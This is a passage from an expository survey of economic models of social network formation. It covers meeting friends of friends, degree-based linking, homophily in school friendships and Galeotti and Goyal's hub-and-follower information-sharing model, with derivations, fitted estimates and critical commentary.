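1. Agent 5 drops agent 3.
2. Agents 3 and 4 link.
3. Agents 3 and 5 link again.
4. Agent 3 drops agent 4.

Each move benefits whoever makes it. In the simulations such cycles were rare, and almost every run ended in a stable network.

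Bilò and colleagues call the model a promising step towards one that yields "all core properties" of real networks. They count short distances, clustering and power-law degrees as core properties. They leave out homophily, which the model can't produce because its agents are identical. In connected networks, triangles appear in every equilibrium when $\sigma(3) \ge 2\sigma(2)$, but moderately unequal degrees result from a particular process and starting point.

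The cost of a bridge is also hard to interpret. For two friends with no other connection, it rises with the size of the population, even if they never meet the additional people. The first link between two groups is the most costly one in this model, whereas it is the most valuable one in the islands model.

### When friends of friends are the people one meets

*Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends* (Jackson and Rogers, 2007) models a network in which common friends affect whom people meet rather than what a link costs. Newcomers join one at a time. Each newcomer meets a few existing members at random, called parents, and then some of the parents' contacts. The newcomer links with a fixed probability to each person they meet. Links are one-way, so a newcomer's links add to other people's in-degree.

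Two numbers determine the in-degrees. The first, $m$, is the average number of links a newcomer forms. The second, $r$, is the number of links to people met at random divided by the number of links to people met through parents. When $t$ people have joined, someone with in-degree $d$ receives a link from the next newcomer with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{rm}{1+r} \;+\; \frac{d}{mt}\cdot\frac{m}{1+r} \;=\; \frac{d + rm}{(1+r)\,t}.$$

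The first term covers the $rm/(1+r)$ links that the newcomer forms through random meetings, which everyone is equally likely to receive. The second covers the $m/(1+r)$ links formed through parents. The network has about $mt$ links, of which $d$ lead to this person, so a newcomer who follows an existing link reaches them with probability $d/(mt)$. Popular people are therefore easier to find and gain links faster, as in preferential attachment, even if nobody prefers them.

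The rest of the derivation, given in the working-paper version, *Search in the Formation of Large Networks* (2004), replaces the random process with its average rate of growth. The person who joined as number $i$ then has an in-degree at time $t$ of

$$d_i(t) = rm\left[\left(\frac{t}{i}\right)^{1/(1+r)} - 1\right].$$

Earlier arrivals always have more links, so the people with in-degree above $d$ are those who joined before a certain point. Solving for that point gives their share of the population:

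$$1 - F(d) = \left(\frac{rm}{d + rm}\right)^{1+r}.$$

When $d$ is much larger than $rm$, the in-degree distribution is close to a power law with an exponent of $2 + r$. At lower in-degrees it departs from a power law, as many real distributions do. As $r$ grows, it approaches an exponential distribution, in which large hubs are very rare. With $r = 0.5$, about 1% of people have more than ten times the average in-degree. The share is 0.14% with $r = 5$ and 0.005% when all meetings are random.

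Triangles form whenever a newcomer links both to a parent and to one of that parent's contacts. Average clustering therefore stays above zero however large the network becomes, whereas it falls to zero under purely random linking or pure preferential attachment. Total clustering, however, falls to zero when $r$ is 1 or less, because a few enormous hubs then account for most of the connected triples, and most of a hub's followers don't know each other. In the model, clustering also falls with degree, at least among well-connected people, as it does in real co-authorship networks.

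### Six networks

Jackson and Rogers fitted the model to six data sets. They took $m$ from the average number of links and estimated $r$ from the shape of the degree distribution.

| Network | Size | Average links | Estimated $r$ | Share of links formed through parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages at Notre Dame | About 326,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Citations among papers on the small-world problem | 396 | 5 | 0.62 | 62% |
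| Co-authorship among economists, 1990s | 81,217 | Just under 2 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Ham radio calls | 44 | 3.5 | 5 | 17% |
| Friendships in a prison | 67 | 2.7 | 590 | 0.2% |
| Romances in a high school | 572 | 0.84 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Published estimates differ somewhat. Kellogg Insight's *Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends* (2008), in which Rogers' university summarizes the research, gives 0.57 for the web pages and 4.7 for the economists. It confirms that the prison and high-school networks look almost entirely random.

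The fitted curves explain between 94% and 99% of the variation in the degree data. These figures are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem, because the fit uses cumulative shares, which fall smoothly in almost any network. Jackson and Rogers warn against judging power laws by eye, because a log-normal distribution can look nearly identical to a power law on the usual plots. Their warning also applies to the later plots by Bilò and colleagues.

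The match on clustering is even weaker evidence, because adjusting a free parameter to fit one number will usually succeed. After estimating $r$, Jackson and Rogers were free to choose $p$, the probability that a newcomer links to someone they meet. For the economists, the model implies average clustering of $0.94p$, so setting $p$ to 0.17 gives the observed 0.16.

Diameter and connectedness are better tests, because Jackson and Rogers didn't use them to fit the model. In simulations of the economists' network, the diameter was between 18 and 36, and the actual diameter is 26. The largest connected group had about 50,000 economists in the simulations but 33,027 in the real network. For the prison network, the predicted diameter is 5 and the actual one is 7.

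We learn least from the model about triangles in the prison, the network closest to ordinary friendship. With $r = 590$, inmates would almost never meet through a common friend, so there would be hardly any triangles beyond those that arise by chance. The working paper's clustering figure for the prison, only 0.0011, would fit this, but it is probably a mistake or uses a different measure, because chance alone would produce clustering of at least 0.04 among 67 people who name an average of 2.7 friends each. The romance network is no help either, because mostly heterosexual couples form almost no triangles.

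The model also involves very little choice. A newcomer accepts or rejects each person at random, regardless of that person's position in the network, and nobody ever drops a link. As Rogers told Kellogg Insight, "We're not modeling decisions based on a utility maximization problem." The model reproduces triangles and hubs through a rule about how people meet, and the resulting networks are not equilibria.

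### Adding payoffs to the meeting process

In *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (König 2016), the best person for a newcomer to link to is the one with the highest degree. Contacts are valuable for the information they pass on, and information decays so quickly along a chain of links that little of it arrives from anyone further away than a contact's own contacts.

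Each newcomer observes $n_s$ existing members at random, together with the people those members chose to link to. König calls $n_s$ the observation radius. The newcomer then forms $m$ links within this sample. Each link goes to the person with the highest sum of two parts, a payoff that rises with degree and a random term that stands for personal compatibility and errors of judgement. With a standard assumption about the random term, the probability that the newcomer's first link goes to person $j$ is

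$$\frac{e^{\beta d_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta d_k}},$$

where the sum covers everyone in the sample. When $\beta$ is zero, degree doesn't matter and the newcomer picks at random. When $\beta$ is very large, the best-connected people always get the links.

If there is almost no noise, the network becomes what König calls a quasi-star, whatever the observation radius. The process starts with $m+1$ people who are all linked to each other. The first newcomer links to $m$ of them, who now have the highest degrees. Everyone else is linked to all $m$ of these people, so the next newcomer sees them no matter whom they sample, and links to them too. Every later newcomer does the same, which produces a core–periphery network with $m$ hubs. If $m$ is at least 2, average clustering is close to 1, because everyone else's contacts are the hubs, who are all linked to each other. Purposeful choice alone therefore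 produces many triangles, but makes degrees far more unequal than in real social networks.

Realistic networks appear at the other extreme, when $\beta = 0$ and newcomers see only a small part of the network. Someone with in-degree $d$ then enters the sample with probability $n_s(1+d)/t$, since a newcomer can observe them directly or through any of the $d$ people who linked to them. The sample contains about $n_s(m+1)$ people, of whom $m$ receive a link. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

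$$\frac{n_s(1+d)}{t} \cdot \frac{m}{n_s(m+1)} = \frac{m(1+d)}{(m+1)\,t}.$$

This is exactly Jackson and Rogers' formula with $r = 1/m$. The tail of the degree distribution follows a power law with exponent $2 + 1/m$, and the clustering of someone with $k$ contacts falls in proportion to $1/k$. As long as the observation radius is small, it cancels out and does not affect the degree distribution. It does affect triangles, because newcomers who sample more people spread the same number of links over more neighbourhoods.

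If newcomers can see everyone and $\beta$ is still zero, degrees follow a geometric distribution, in which large hubs are very rare, and clustering falls to zero as the network grows. Payoffs have no effect in either case, so only the limited view of the network can explain the difference.

### Choice or meetings?

König's estimates give some idea of how much choice contributes in real networks. He fitted an extended version of the model to three collaboration networks. In this version, newcomers see contacts in both directions, and some form no links. Standard deviations of the estimates are in brackets.

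| | Inventors of drugs, 2009 | Condensed-matter physicists, 2003 | Economists, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27,492 | 23,133 | 24,721 |
| Average degree | 3.5 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Average clustering | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Observation radius $n_s$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Links per newcomer $m$ | 4.6 (0.5) | 5.3 (0.5) | 4.7 (0.4) |
| Weight on degree $\beta$ | 0.48 (0.32) | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.002 (0.0015) |

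For economists, having five more contacts than someone else in the sample raises the odds of being chosen by about 1%. For physicists it raises them by 36%, but that estimate is smaller than its standard deviation. Popularity seems to matter much only among inventors, where five more contacts multiply the odds by about eleven, and that estimate is also imprecise. In two of the three networks, then, newcomers in the fitted model choose almost at random among the people they happen to see. A direct test would be to set $\beta$ to zero and see how much worse the model fits.

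König reports that the simulated networks closely match the real ones in degrees, clustering at each degree and the sizes of connected groups. They also reproduce the tendency of well-connected people to work with each other, which he says the undirected version of Jackson and Rogers' model gets wrong. He concludes that local search is important in all three fields and that economists search more widely, since their observation radius is 2 instead of 1.

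The lower clustering among economists may reflect smaller teams rather than a wider search. König links every pair of inventors named on the same patent, so a patent with five inventors creates ten links and ten triangles at once, without anyone meeting a friend of a friend. Jackson and Rogers ignored this problem for economists because only 11% of the papers in their data had three or more authors, but warned that it would be more serious in fields with larger teams.

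The choices in König's model are also narrow. Newcomers decide whom to link to but not how many links to form, a new link never makes them worse off, and existing members can't refuse. The model by Bilò and colleagues gives a much fuller account of choice, because people can refuse or drop links and base both decisions on costs. However, the degrees depend on the starting network, and the hubs are smaller than those in real data.

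### Models that start from the feature itself

A modeller can get the right features more directly by building them into the payoffs or the setting. In the game by Brautbar and Kearns, players want high clustering for its own sake, and the equilibria include very different networks. Separate triangles, which split the population into groups of three, are an equilibrium at any link price below 1. Other equilibria are connected and tree-like, with triangles in place of single links, and can have a large or a small diameter.

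In an equilibrium that Brautbar and Kearns call "popular victims", two people are linked and everybody else links to both of them. With 101 people, each follower has clustering of 1, while the two hubs have clustering of 0.02. This is the same network as König's quasi-star with $m = 2$, but König's newcomers want popular contacts, whereas these followers want two contacts who know each other. We therefore can't infer the motive from the network's shape.

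Players may also struggle to find such equilibria. Brautbar and Kearns prove that no efficient method can find a player's best set of links, or even reliably come close, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). If players change only one link at a time, they can return to the starting network after six moves.

*Navigable Networks as Nash Equilibria of Navigation Games* (2014), by Gulyás and co-authors, builds the feature into the setting instead. Players in its game occupy random points in a hyperbolic plane, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. They want as few links as possible while still being able to send a message to anyone by passing it, at each step, to the contact closest to the target. Gulyás and co-authors find that the equilibria share basic structural properties with real networks.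 They don't claim that real networks evolve to be navigable, and they describe the equilibria as "navigation skeletons", the smallest sets of links that navigation depends on.

Bilò and colleagues attribute the high clustering and power-law degrees of these equilibria mainly to the hyperbolic plane. Most randomly placed points lie near its edge, while the few near the centre are relatively close to everyone and become hubs. Points close to the same point also tend to be close to each other, which creates triangles. Closely related random networks on the same plane have both features even though nobody in them chooses links.

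## The friendship search model: preferences, meetings and homophily

Most of the models so far can't produce homophily, because the people in them are identical. The islands model has groups, but only by assumption. *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) borrows an idea from labour economics to explain three patterns of friendship between racial groups in US schools. In its model, students search for friends the way workers search for jobs, until further search is no longer worth the effort.

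### Three patterns in 84 schools

The data come from Add Health, a national survey of US adolescents that began in 1994. Students saw a list of everyone in their school and could name up to five friends of each sex. Currarini and colleagues counted a friendship if either student named the other. They treated each racial group in each school as one observation, which gave 305 observations from 84 schools.

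The first pattern is that students in larger groups have a larger share of same-group friends. This would be true even if students chose friends at random.

The second is that students in larger groups have more friends. The average is roughly 6 for groups that are a small minority in their school and over 8 for groups that make up nearly all of it. But the trend is weak. A straight line through the data rises only from 5.9 to 7.8, and in a similar regression group size explains less than 8% of the variation.

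The third pattern concerns inbreeding homophily, which Coleman's index measures. One school in the survey had 255 students, of whom 51% were white and 38% were Black. In both groups, 85% of friendships were with students of the same race. The index is therefore

$$\frac{0.85-0.51}{1-0.51} \approx 0.69 \ \text{ for white students}, \qquad \frac{0.85-0.38}{1-0.38} \approx 0.76 \ \text{ for Black students}.$$

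Across all the schools, the index is close to zero for groups that make up a very small or very large share of their school, and highest for mid-sized groups. A curve fitted to the data reaches about 0.54 for a group that makes up half of its school. This pattern is much better supported than the second, since a curve of this kind explains 73% of the variation.

### When to stop looking for friends

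In the model, students arrive without friends and meet other students at a steady rate. Searching costs them $c$ per unit of time, which we can take as the time needed to make one friend. They befriend everyone they meet, so their only decision is when to stop. Someone with $s$ friends from their own group and $d$ from other groups has a utility, before search costs, of

$$U(s,d) = (s + \gamma d)^{\alpha}.$$

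The number $\gamma$ measures preference bias. If it is 0.8, a friend from another group is worth 80% as much as one from the student's own group, and if it is 1, students don't care which group a friend belongs to. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so each additional friend is worth less than the last.

Let $q$ be the share of a student's meetings that are with their own group. After searching for time $t$, the student has $qt$ friends from that group and $(1-q)t$ from others. Utility minus the cost of searching is highest when the student stops at

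$$t = \left(\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \big[\gamma + (1-\gamma)q\big]^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} .$$

The term in square brackets is the average value of the people the student meets. When $\gamma$ is below 1, students who mostly meet their own group gain more from searching, so they search longer and make more friends.

Their decisions also affect everyone else, because students who search for longer are easier to meet. If group $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the students and searches for time $t_i$, its share of those searching at any moment is $w_i t_i / \sum_j w_j t_j$. When meetings are unbiased, $q_i$ equals this share. In equilibrium, each group's search time is the best response to the mix of people it meets, which depends on every group's search time.

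Suppose two thirds of students belong to one group and one third to another, with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$ and $c = 0.16$. If the students searching for friends had the same mix of groups as the school, members of the larger group would stop at 8.1 friends and members of the smaller group at 6.5. But then the larger group would make up 71% of those searching, more than its 67% share of the school. That gives its members a reason to search for longer, while the others stop sooner. The numbers are consistent when the larger group makes up 73% of the searchers, and its members have 8.5 friends each while the others have 6.2. Utility in this model is proportional to the number of friends, so members of the smaller group are 27% worse off even though both groups have the same tastes.

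### What each bias explains

Preference bias alone produces the second pattern, as the example shows, but it can't produce the third. In the example, the index is 0.20 for the larger group and −0.10 for the smaller one. With unbiased meetings, the groups' shares of the searchers add up to one, as do their shares of the population, so if one group's share of the searchers is larger than its share of the population, some other group's must be smaller. Two groups of equal size would both have an index of zero, although in the schools the index is highest for groups of about that size.

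Meeting bias allows every group to meet its own members more often than its share of the searchers. For two groups, Currarini and colleagues replace the condition $q_1 + q_2 = 1$ with

$$q_1^{\beta} + q_2^{\beta} = 1,$$

where $\beta = 1$ means no bias and higher values mean more. They also require the two groups to have the same total number of meetings with each other. With $\beta = 2$ and no preference bias, the index is 0.41 for two equal groups. It falls to 0.30 when one group has 10% of the students and to 0.17 when it has 2%. This is the third pattern. But with $\gamma = 1$ the square bracket in the formula for $t$ is always 1, so everyone has the same number of friends and the second pattern disappears.

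Currarini and colleagues therefore conclude that, within their model, both biases are necessary. The values that fit the schools best are $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $c = 0.04$. With these values, the model fits the shape of the patterns better than their size. The number of friends rises from 7.1 for students who never meet their own group to 7.5 for students who meet only their own group, about a fifth of the increase in the data.

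### Estimates by race

In a follow-up, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance*, let both biases differ between races. They infer preference bias from how strongly a group's number of friends depends on the share of its own members among the people it meets. They compare groups within the same school, so the unknown cost of searching cancels out. Meeting bias then comes from the formula

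$$q_i = \left(\text{group } i\text{'s share of those searching}\right)^{1/\beta_i}.$$

If a group makes up half of the searchers and has a $\beta$ of 7, about 91% of its meetings ($0.5^{1/7}$) are with its own members. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each group.

| Group | Value of a friend of another race, $\gamma$ | Meeting bias, $\beta$ | Same-race meetings if the group is half of those searching |
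|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.90 | 7 | 91% |
| Black | 0.55 | 7.5 | 91% |
| Hispanic | 0.65 | 2.5 | 76% |
| White | 0.75 | 1 | 50% |

On these estimates, Asian students care little about race when choosing friends but rarely meet students of other races. White students prefer white friends but meet people roughly in proportion to each race's share of the school. The estimates may understate how much Asian students prefer friends from their own group, because the survey combines Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Indian and other Asian students into one category and counts friendships between these groups as same-race.

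The estimate for white students is hard to believe. In the example school, 85% of white students' friends were white. If their meetings were unbiased, 85% of the students searching would have to be white, although only 51% of the school's students were. White students would then have to search more than five times as long as the others and end up with more than five times as many friends. In the supporting information for the 2010 study, estimating each race separately gives a white meeting bias of 2.1, the same as the Asian one. Currarini and colleagues consider the separate estimates less accurate because each one leaves out how the friendships of different groups in a school depend on each other.

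The Hispanic preference estimate is also doubtful. With $\gamma = 0.65$ and the estimated $\alpha$ of 0.55, Hispanic students who met only Hispanic students should have about 70% more friends than those who met none. Across schools, however, the number of friends falls as the Hispanic share rises, from 6.6 to 4.1 on the fitted line. Much of this decline comes from one school, where 89% of students were Hispanic and averaged fewer than five friends. This comparison doesn't support the estimate, but it doesn't refute it, because search costs may differ between schools.

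School size affects meetings more than preferences. When Currarini and colleagues split the schools at 1,000 students, the estimated meeting bias for Black students was 6 in the smaller schools and 9 in the larger ones. The estimate rose from 2 to 6.5 for Hispanic students, fell from 6.5 to 3 for Asian students and stayed at 1 for white students. The overall difference in meeting bias was statistically significant, but the difference in preference bias was not. One possible reason is that large schools offer more clubs and sort students into more classes, so students have more opportunities to stay within their own group.

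Meetings are difficult to separate from preferences because students choose their clubs. Schools with more clubs and sports have more inbreeding homophily (a correlation of 0.26), and Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of meeting bias may include some choice. It may also include triangle closure, since students who meet friends of friends will mostly meet their own group if their first friends belong to it.

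### Refusals and faster meetings

The model can separate the two biases only because it assumes that students befriend everyone they meet. In the model, preferences then affect only how long students search, so any remaining homophily must come from meetings. In a supplement to their paper, Currarini and colleagues relax this assumption by letting students have enough friends from one group while still wanting more from another. Students may then refuse a friendship, and inbreeding homophily can arise without any meeting bias.

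Suppose two groups are the same size, each student meets six people from each group, and nobody wants more than two friends from the other group. Each student ends up with six friends from their own group and two from the other, so both groups have an index of 0.5 even though meetings are unbiased. Currarini and colleagues left refusals out of the main model, accepting "some loss of generality", because with refusals a student's choices would depend on whom they had already met.

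The second pattern, that members of larger groups have more friends, also has a rival explanation. They may meet people faster, for instance because they face fewer language barriers, and so make more friends without caring about anyone's race. Meetings alone could then explain this pattern, and preferences alone could explain inbreeding, which is the reverse of what the main model implies. Choosing between these accounts would require data on who met whom, which the survey doesn't include.

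A different problem arises when researchers infer preferences from friendships without modelling the search. *Preference or opportunity?* (2009) considers students who prefer friends of their own ethnicity but would rather have any friend than none. In a school where their group is a small minority, they may make many friends outside it early on, so their preference looks weak. In a more mixed school, the same students would form a more segregated network, and their preference would look strong. Estimated preferences can therefore differ between schools even when students' tastes are the same.

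### Choosing where to search

The search model takes meeting bias as given. Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo (2016), in *A Simple Model of Homophily in Social Networks*, derive it from people's choice of where to look for friends. People in their model have no preference for their own group. Each gets a fixed number of random draws and can take them from their own group for free or from the whole population at a cost. The cost might be the effort of learning a language, travelling or changing one's habits.

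The disadvantage of staying within a small group is that people keep meeting the same few members. With 10 draws from a group of size $m$, the expected number of different people is

$$m\left[1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{10}\right].$$

This comes to 6.5 contacts for a group of 10, 9.6 for a group of 100, and almost 10 for a whole school of 1,000. Suppose searching the whole school is worthwhile only if it adds more than one contact. Members of the group of 10 will then do it, because they gain 3.4 contacts, but members of the group of 100 won't. The cutoff in this example is 41 members. In general, members of groups above some size search only within their own group, while members of smaller groups search everywhere.

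Whether a group keeps to itself depends on its number of members rather than its share of the population. A minority of 5% has 25 members in a school of 500 and 100 members in a school of 2,000. If the dividing line were around 40 members, the minority would mix in the small school and keep to itself in the large one. This fits the 2010 data, in which inbreeding was significantly higher in large schools for minorities but not for majorities. Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo also report that, in individual data on friendships and on US marriages, people were more likely to stay within their group if it was large in absolute terms, even after controlling for its share of the population.

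The model reproduces the full hump shape only with an additional assumption. When people can form a link without the other's consent, small groups that search everywhere have an index near zero, and nothing in the model makes the index rise with group size. Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo therefore give everyone a few extra draws from their own group and a few from the whole population. The index then rises with size among small groups, is high for middle-sized groups and falls for groups that make up nearly everyone. But if the extra draws are few, the index for middle-sized groups is close to 1, well above the typical level in the schools.

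The model also reproduces the second pattern less well. In the example, members of small groups search the whole school and meet almost 10 different people, while members of a group of 41 meet about 9. Small groups would therefore have slightly more friends rather than fewer.

If links require consent, as marriages do, people who search outside their group can meet only outsiders who are doing the same. There are then several equilibria, including one in which every group keeps to itself because nobody from any other group is looking. A population could therefore remain completely segregated even if searching more widely took very little effort.

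### Changing who meets whom in Recife

If homophily comes mainly from meetings, mixing students should reduce it. Alvarez, Pinto and Ponczek (2022) examined this in *Homophily in preferences or meetings?*, using data from 161 classrooms in 30 primary schools in Recife, Brazil. The 1,589 pupils named the classmates with whom they would study, talk or play, in the middle and at the end of the 2014 school year.

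In each round of their model, one pupil can start, keep or end a friendship with one particular classmate. The pupil considers only the immediate benefit, which can depend on whether the friendship is mutual and on who the classmate's other friends are. Unlike in the search model, pupils can refuse or drop friendships.

Alvarez and colleagues use the alphabetical class list to separate meetings from preferences. Teachers may group pupils by their position on the list, but pupils have no obvious reason to prefer friends whose names are close to their own. The probability of a friendship is 0.2 percentage points lower for each additional place between two pupils on the list.

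Alvarez and colleagues then simulated the second half of the year under different rules. In one simulation, all pairs were equally likely to meet. In another, pupils who met became or stayed friends with probability 1/2, whatever their preferences. The first two rows of the table show how differences between pupils changed the probability of a friendship, with skill measured on a logarithmic scale.

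| | Data | Fitted model | Random meetings | Random friendships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in cognitive skill | −0.128 | −0.117 | −0.188 | −0.040 |
| Different sex | −0.186 | −0.158 | −0.222 | −0.088 |
| Share of possible friendships that exist | 0.179 | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.120 |

Removing preferences cut homophily in cognitive skill by about two thirds, whereas removing meeting bias did not reduce it. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that preferences matter more in these classrooms.

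The apparent increase under random meetings is less informative because the number of friendships also changes. The fitted model produces only about half as many friendships as there are in the data, and making meetings random nearly doubles that number. When there are more friendships overall, the same selectivity produces a larger difference in probabilities. Dividing the first row by the last gives 1.4 for the fitted model, 1.15 for random meetings and 0.3 for random friendships. By this measure, random meetings reduce homophily slightly, and preferences are still by far the more important cause.

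There was also no clear meeting bias by skill to remove. The estimate is 0.18, but plausible values range from −1.4 to 1.8. This isn't surprising, since the data cover a median of ten pupils per classroom, and classmates see each other every day. Groups have much more room to avoid each other in a US high school with over a thousand students, so the Recife results don't contradict the American estimates.

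Alvarez and colleagues also simulated tracking, which places pupils of similar skill in the same classroom. Pupils were better off at first because they met more classmates they liked, but almost all of the advantage had disappeared by the end of the school year.

Evidence from Peru suggests a larger role for meetings. *Proximity, Similarity, and Friendship Formation* (Gitmez and Zárate, 2022) uses an experiment in selective boarding schools that randomly varied how physically close students were. The results fit a model in which people learn about each other through contact, so that proximity matters more for friendships between dissimilar students than between similar ones. Because the experiment changed who was near whom, it provides more direct evidence about the effect of meetings than the Recife simulations.

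### Predicting the whole network

The search model predicts how many friends members of each group have inside and outside the group, but not who is friends with whom. A student with six friends from their own group and two from another fits the model equally well whether all eight know each other or none do. The model therefore makes no prediction about triangles. It produces no hubs, because everyone in a group stops at the same number of friends.

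Bullinger, Lenzner and Melnichenko (2022), in *Network Creation with Homophilic Agents*, do predict whole networks. They add groups to the network creation game, in which people pay for links and want short distances to everyone else. Links require consent, and the test is pairwise stability. In one of their two versions, person $u$ tries to minimise

$$\alpha\left(d_u + \sum_{k=1}^{e_u}\frac{1}{k}\right) + \sum_v d(u,v),$$

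where $d_u$ is the number of $u$'s contacts, $e_u$ is how many of them belong to other groups, and $d(u,v)$ is the distance to person $v$. Here $\alpha$ is the basic price of a link. A link within the group costs $\alpha$. The first link outside it costs $2\alpha$, the second $1.5\alpha$ and the third about $1.33\alpha$, because people get used to dealing with outsiders. In the other version, all links become less costly as a person gains same-group contacts, and the results are similar.

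Suppose there are two groups and $\alpha$ is just below 1.

1. A link within a group costs less than 1 and shortens at least one distance by a step, so everyone links to everyone in their own group.
2. A link between two people three steps apart costs each of them less than 2 and saves at least two steps, so no two people are that far apart. This requires everyone in at least one of the groups to have an outside contact.
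3. Someone with several outside contacts could drop one and be only one step further from that person. The saving is more than 1, so nobody keeps more than one outside contact.

Every stable network therefore consists of two complete groups, in which each member of the smaller group is linked to exactly one member of the larger group, and no two are linked to the same one. With groups of 40 and 60, only 40 of the 2,590 links cross between the groups. Coleman's index is about 0.96 for the smaller group and 0.97 for the larger one, average clustering is 0.97 and the diameter is 2. These networks are much more segregated than the typical school. They have no hubs, since everyone has 40, 59 or 60 contacts.

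The result holds in every equilibrium only when the price $\alpha$ is in a narrow range. The third step requires $\alpha$ to be above $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the size of the larger group, so if that group has 60 people, $\alpha$ must be between 0.984 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the segregated network is still stable, but so is the complete network, where the index is about zero. In a third stable network, one member of the smaller group is linked to everybody, and there are no other links between the groups.

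At higher prices, stable networks can have hubs and almost any degree of homophily. For example, two triangle-free networks are stable when $\alpha$ is at least 4/3. One has a separate star for each group, with a link between the two hubs. In the other, the hubs are swapped, so everyone's contacts belong to the other group.

Bullinger and colleagues simulated two groups of 500 people who started from sparse networks and added or dropped one link at a time, with the model's link-cost parameter set between 5 and 255. Segregation was generally low at low values of this parameter and high at high values. It also tended to be higher when the starting network was segregated. When people could add links but never drop them, populations that started out mixed became only moderately segregated, even at values that otherwise led to strong segregation. Bullinger and colleagues see this as a way to avoid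 segregation by creating contact between groups early, but it depends on those first friendships lasting even when people would prefer to end them.

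## The information-sharing model: a few hubs and many followers

In the friendship search model, everyone in a group ends up with the same number of friends. Information sharing is much less even. In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) start from studies that found a small minority informing everyone else, and ask whether this could happen among people who are all alike.

The oldest of these studies date from the 1940s and 1950s, when Paul Lazarsfeld, Elihu Katz and others asked Americans how they chose candidates, films, fashions and brands. Personal contacts mattered more than the mass media, and 20% of a sample of 4,000 people were the main source of information for the rest. The sample size is uncertain, because in an earlier version of the paper Galeotti and Goyal (2008) describe the sample as 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. In 1987, Lawrence Feick and Linda Price found that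 25% of 1,400 consumers knew a lot about food, household goods, medicines and beauty products, and that others often consulted them.

The pattern also appears online. Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic, in *Expertise Networks in Online Communities*, studied the Java Forum, where programmers help each other with Java. Of its roughly 14,000 users, 55% only asked questions, 13% only answered them and 12% did both.

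The influencers in such surveys are economically and demographically similar to everyone else, but they pay more attention to market information and enjoy collecting it. The star in the connections model describes them poorly because its hub knows no more than anyone else. Galeotti and Goyal therefore let people choose how much information to gather as well as whom to link to.

### Gathering information or getting it from others

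Person $i$ gathers an amount $x_i$, for example by comparing prices or trying out products. Whoever starts a link pays for it, as with a phone call, and both people then learn what the other has gathered. They don't pass on what they heard from third parties. Utility is

$$u_i = f\Big(x_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j\Big) - c\,x_i - k\,\ell_i ,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of $i$'s contacts, $\ell_i$ is the number of links $i$ pays for, $c$ is the cost of gathering one unit and $k$ is the cost of a link. Each additional unit of information is worth less than the last. A person on their own gathers until one more unit is worth only $c$, and this amount is $\hat y$.

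Suppose $f(y) = 2\sqrt{y}$, $c = 1$ and $k = 0.3$. One more unit is worth $1/\sqrt{y}$, which equals the cost of 1 when $y = 1$, so $\hat y = 1$. Someone without contacts gathers 1 unit and has a utility of 2 − 1 = 1.

If a link costs more than $c\hat y$, nobody forms one. If it costs less, Galeotti and Goyal prove that every strict equilibrium is a core–periphery network in which only the hubs gather information. Here is the argument with the numbers above.

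1. Anyone who gathers information has exactly 1 unit in total, including what their contacts gather. With less they would gather more, and with more they would cut back. For the same reason, nobody has less than 1.
2. A link is worth paying for only if the other person gathers more than 0.3. Otherwise the payer could drop the link and gather the same amount for 0.3 or less.
3. Everyone who gathers is linked to everyone else who gathers. If Ann and Bob each gathered more than 0.3 and were not linked, whichever of them gathered more could link to the other and cut back by more than 0.3. Two people who each gathered less than that wouldn't link to each other, but both would link to the larger gatherers, who would then have more than 1 unit.
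4. Each gatherer therefore has access to everything that anyone gathers, so by step 1 the total is exactly 1.
5. People who gather nothing still need 1 unit, so they must link to every gatherer. This makes the gatherers hubs and everyone else followers.
6. By step 2, each hub gathers more than 0.3. Together they gather 1, so there can be at most three of them.

In general, the number of hubs can't exceed $c\hat y/k$. This limit doesn't depend on population size, so it is the same for a village of 100 and a country of 100 million. In the example, there can be only one hub if links cost more than 0.5.

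The table compares the possible outcomes for 100 people. It assumes that the hubs share the information gathering equally and that, when there are three hubs, each pays for one link to another.

| Hubs | Each hub gathers | Utility of a hub | Utility of a follower | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 169.3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.2 and 1.5 | 1.4 | 139.9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.37 | 1.1 | 110.8 |

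A single hub does all the gathering and is worse off than its followers, whereas three hubs are better off than theirs. Total utility is highest with one hub because the population gathers the same amount in each case but forms the fewest links. Even that hub gathers far too little because it ignores the benefit to others. In a numerical example by Galeotti and Goyal, with different costs and benefits, the hub gathers 1 unit when the best amount for $n$ people is $2n - 1$, or 199 for 100 people.

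The result depends on the equilibrium being strict. Suppose that, at the same costs, three people gather 0.3 each, and seven others gather 0.1 each and pay for links to all three. Everyone then has 1 unit. The three larger gatherers gain nothing by linking to each other, because a link would cost exactly as much as it saved. Ten such separate groups form a Nash equilibrium for 100 people in which everyone gathers, nobody has more than seven contacts and there are no triangles.

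### A slight advantage selects a single hub

When people are identical, the theory doesn't determine who becomes a hub. Suppose instead that gathering a unit of information costs Ann 0.99 and everyone else 1. She then wants about 1.02 units in total, slightly more than the others.

If Bob also gathered enough to be worth a link, everyone would link to him, and he would have access to all 1.02 units that people gathered. But people with the ordinary cost stop gathering once they have 1 unit, so Bob would cut back. Ann is therefore the only possible hub. In one strict equilibrium she gathers everything, and in another each of her followers also gathers a tiny amount. The same results hold if Ann's costs are ordinary but she values information slightly more than the others do.

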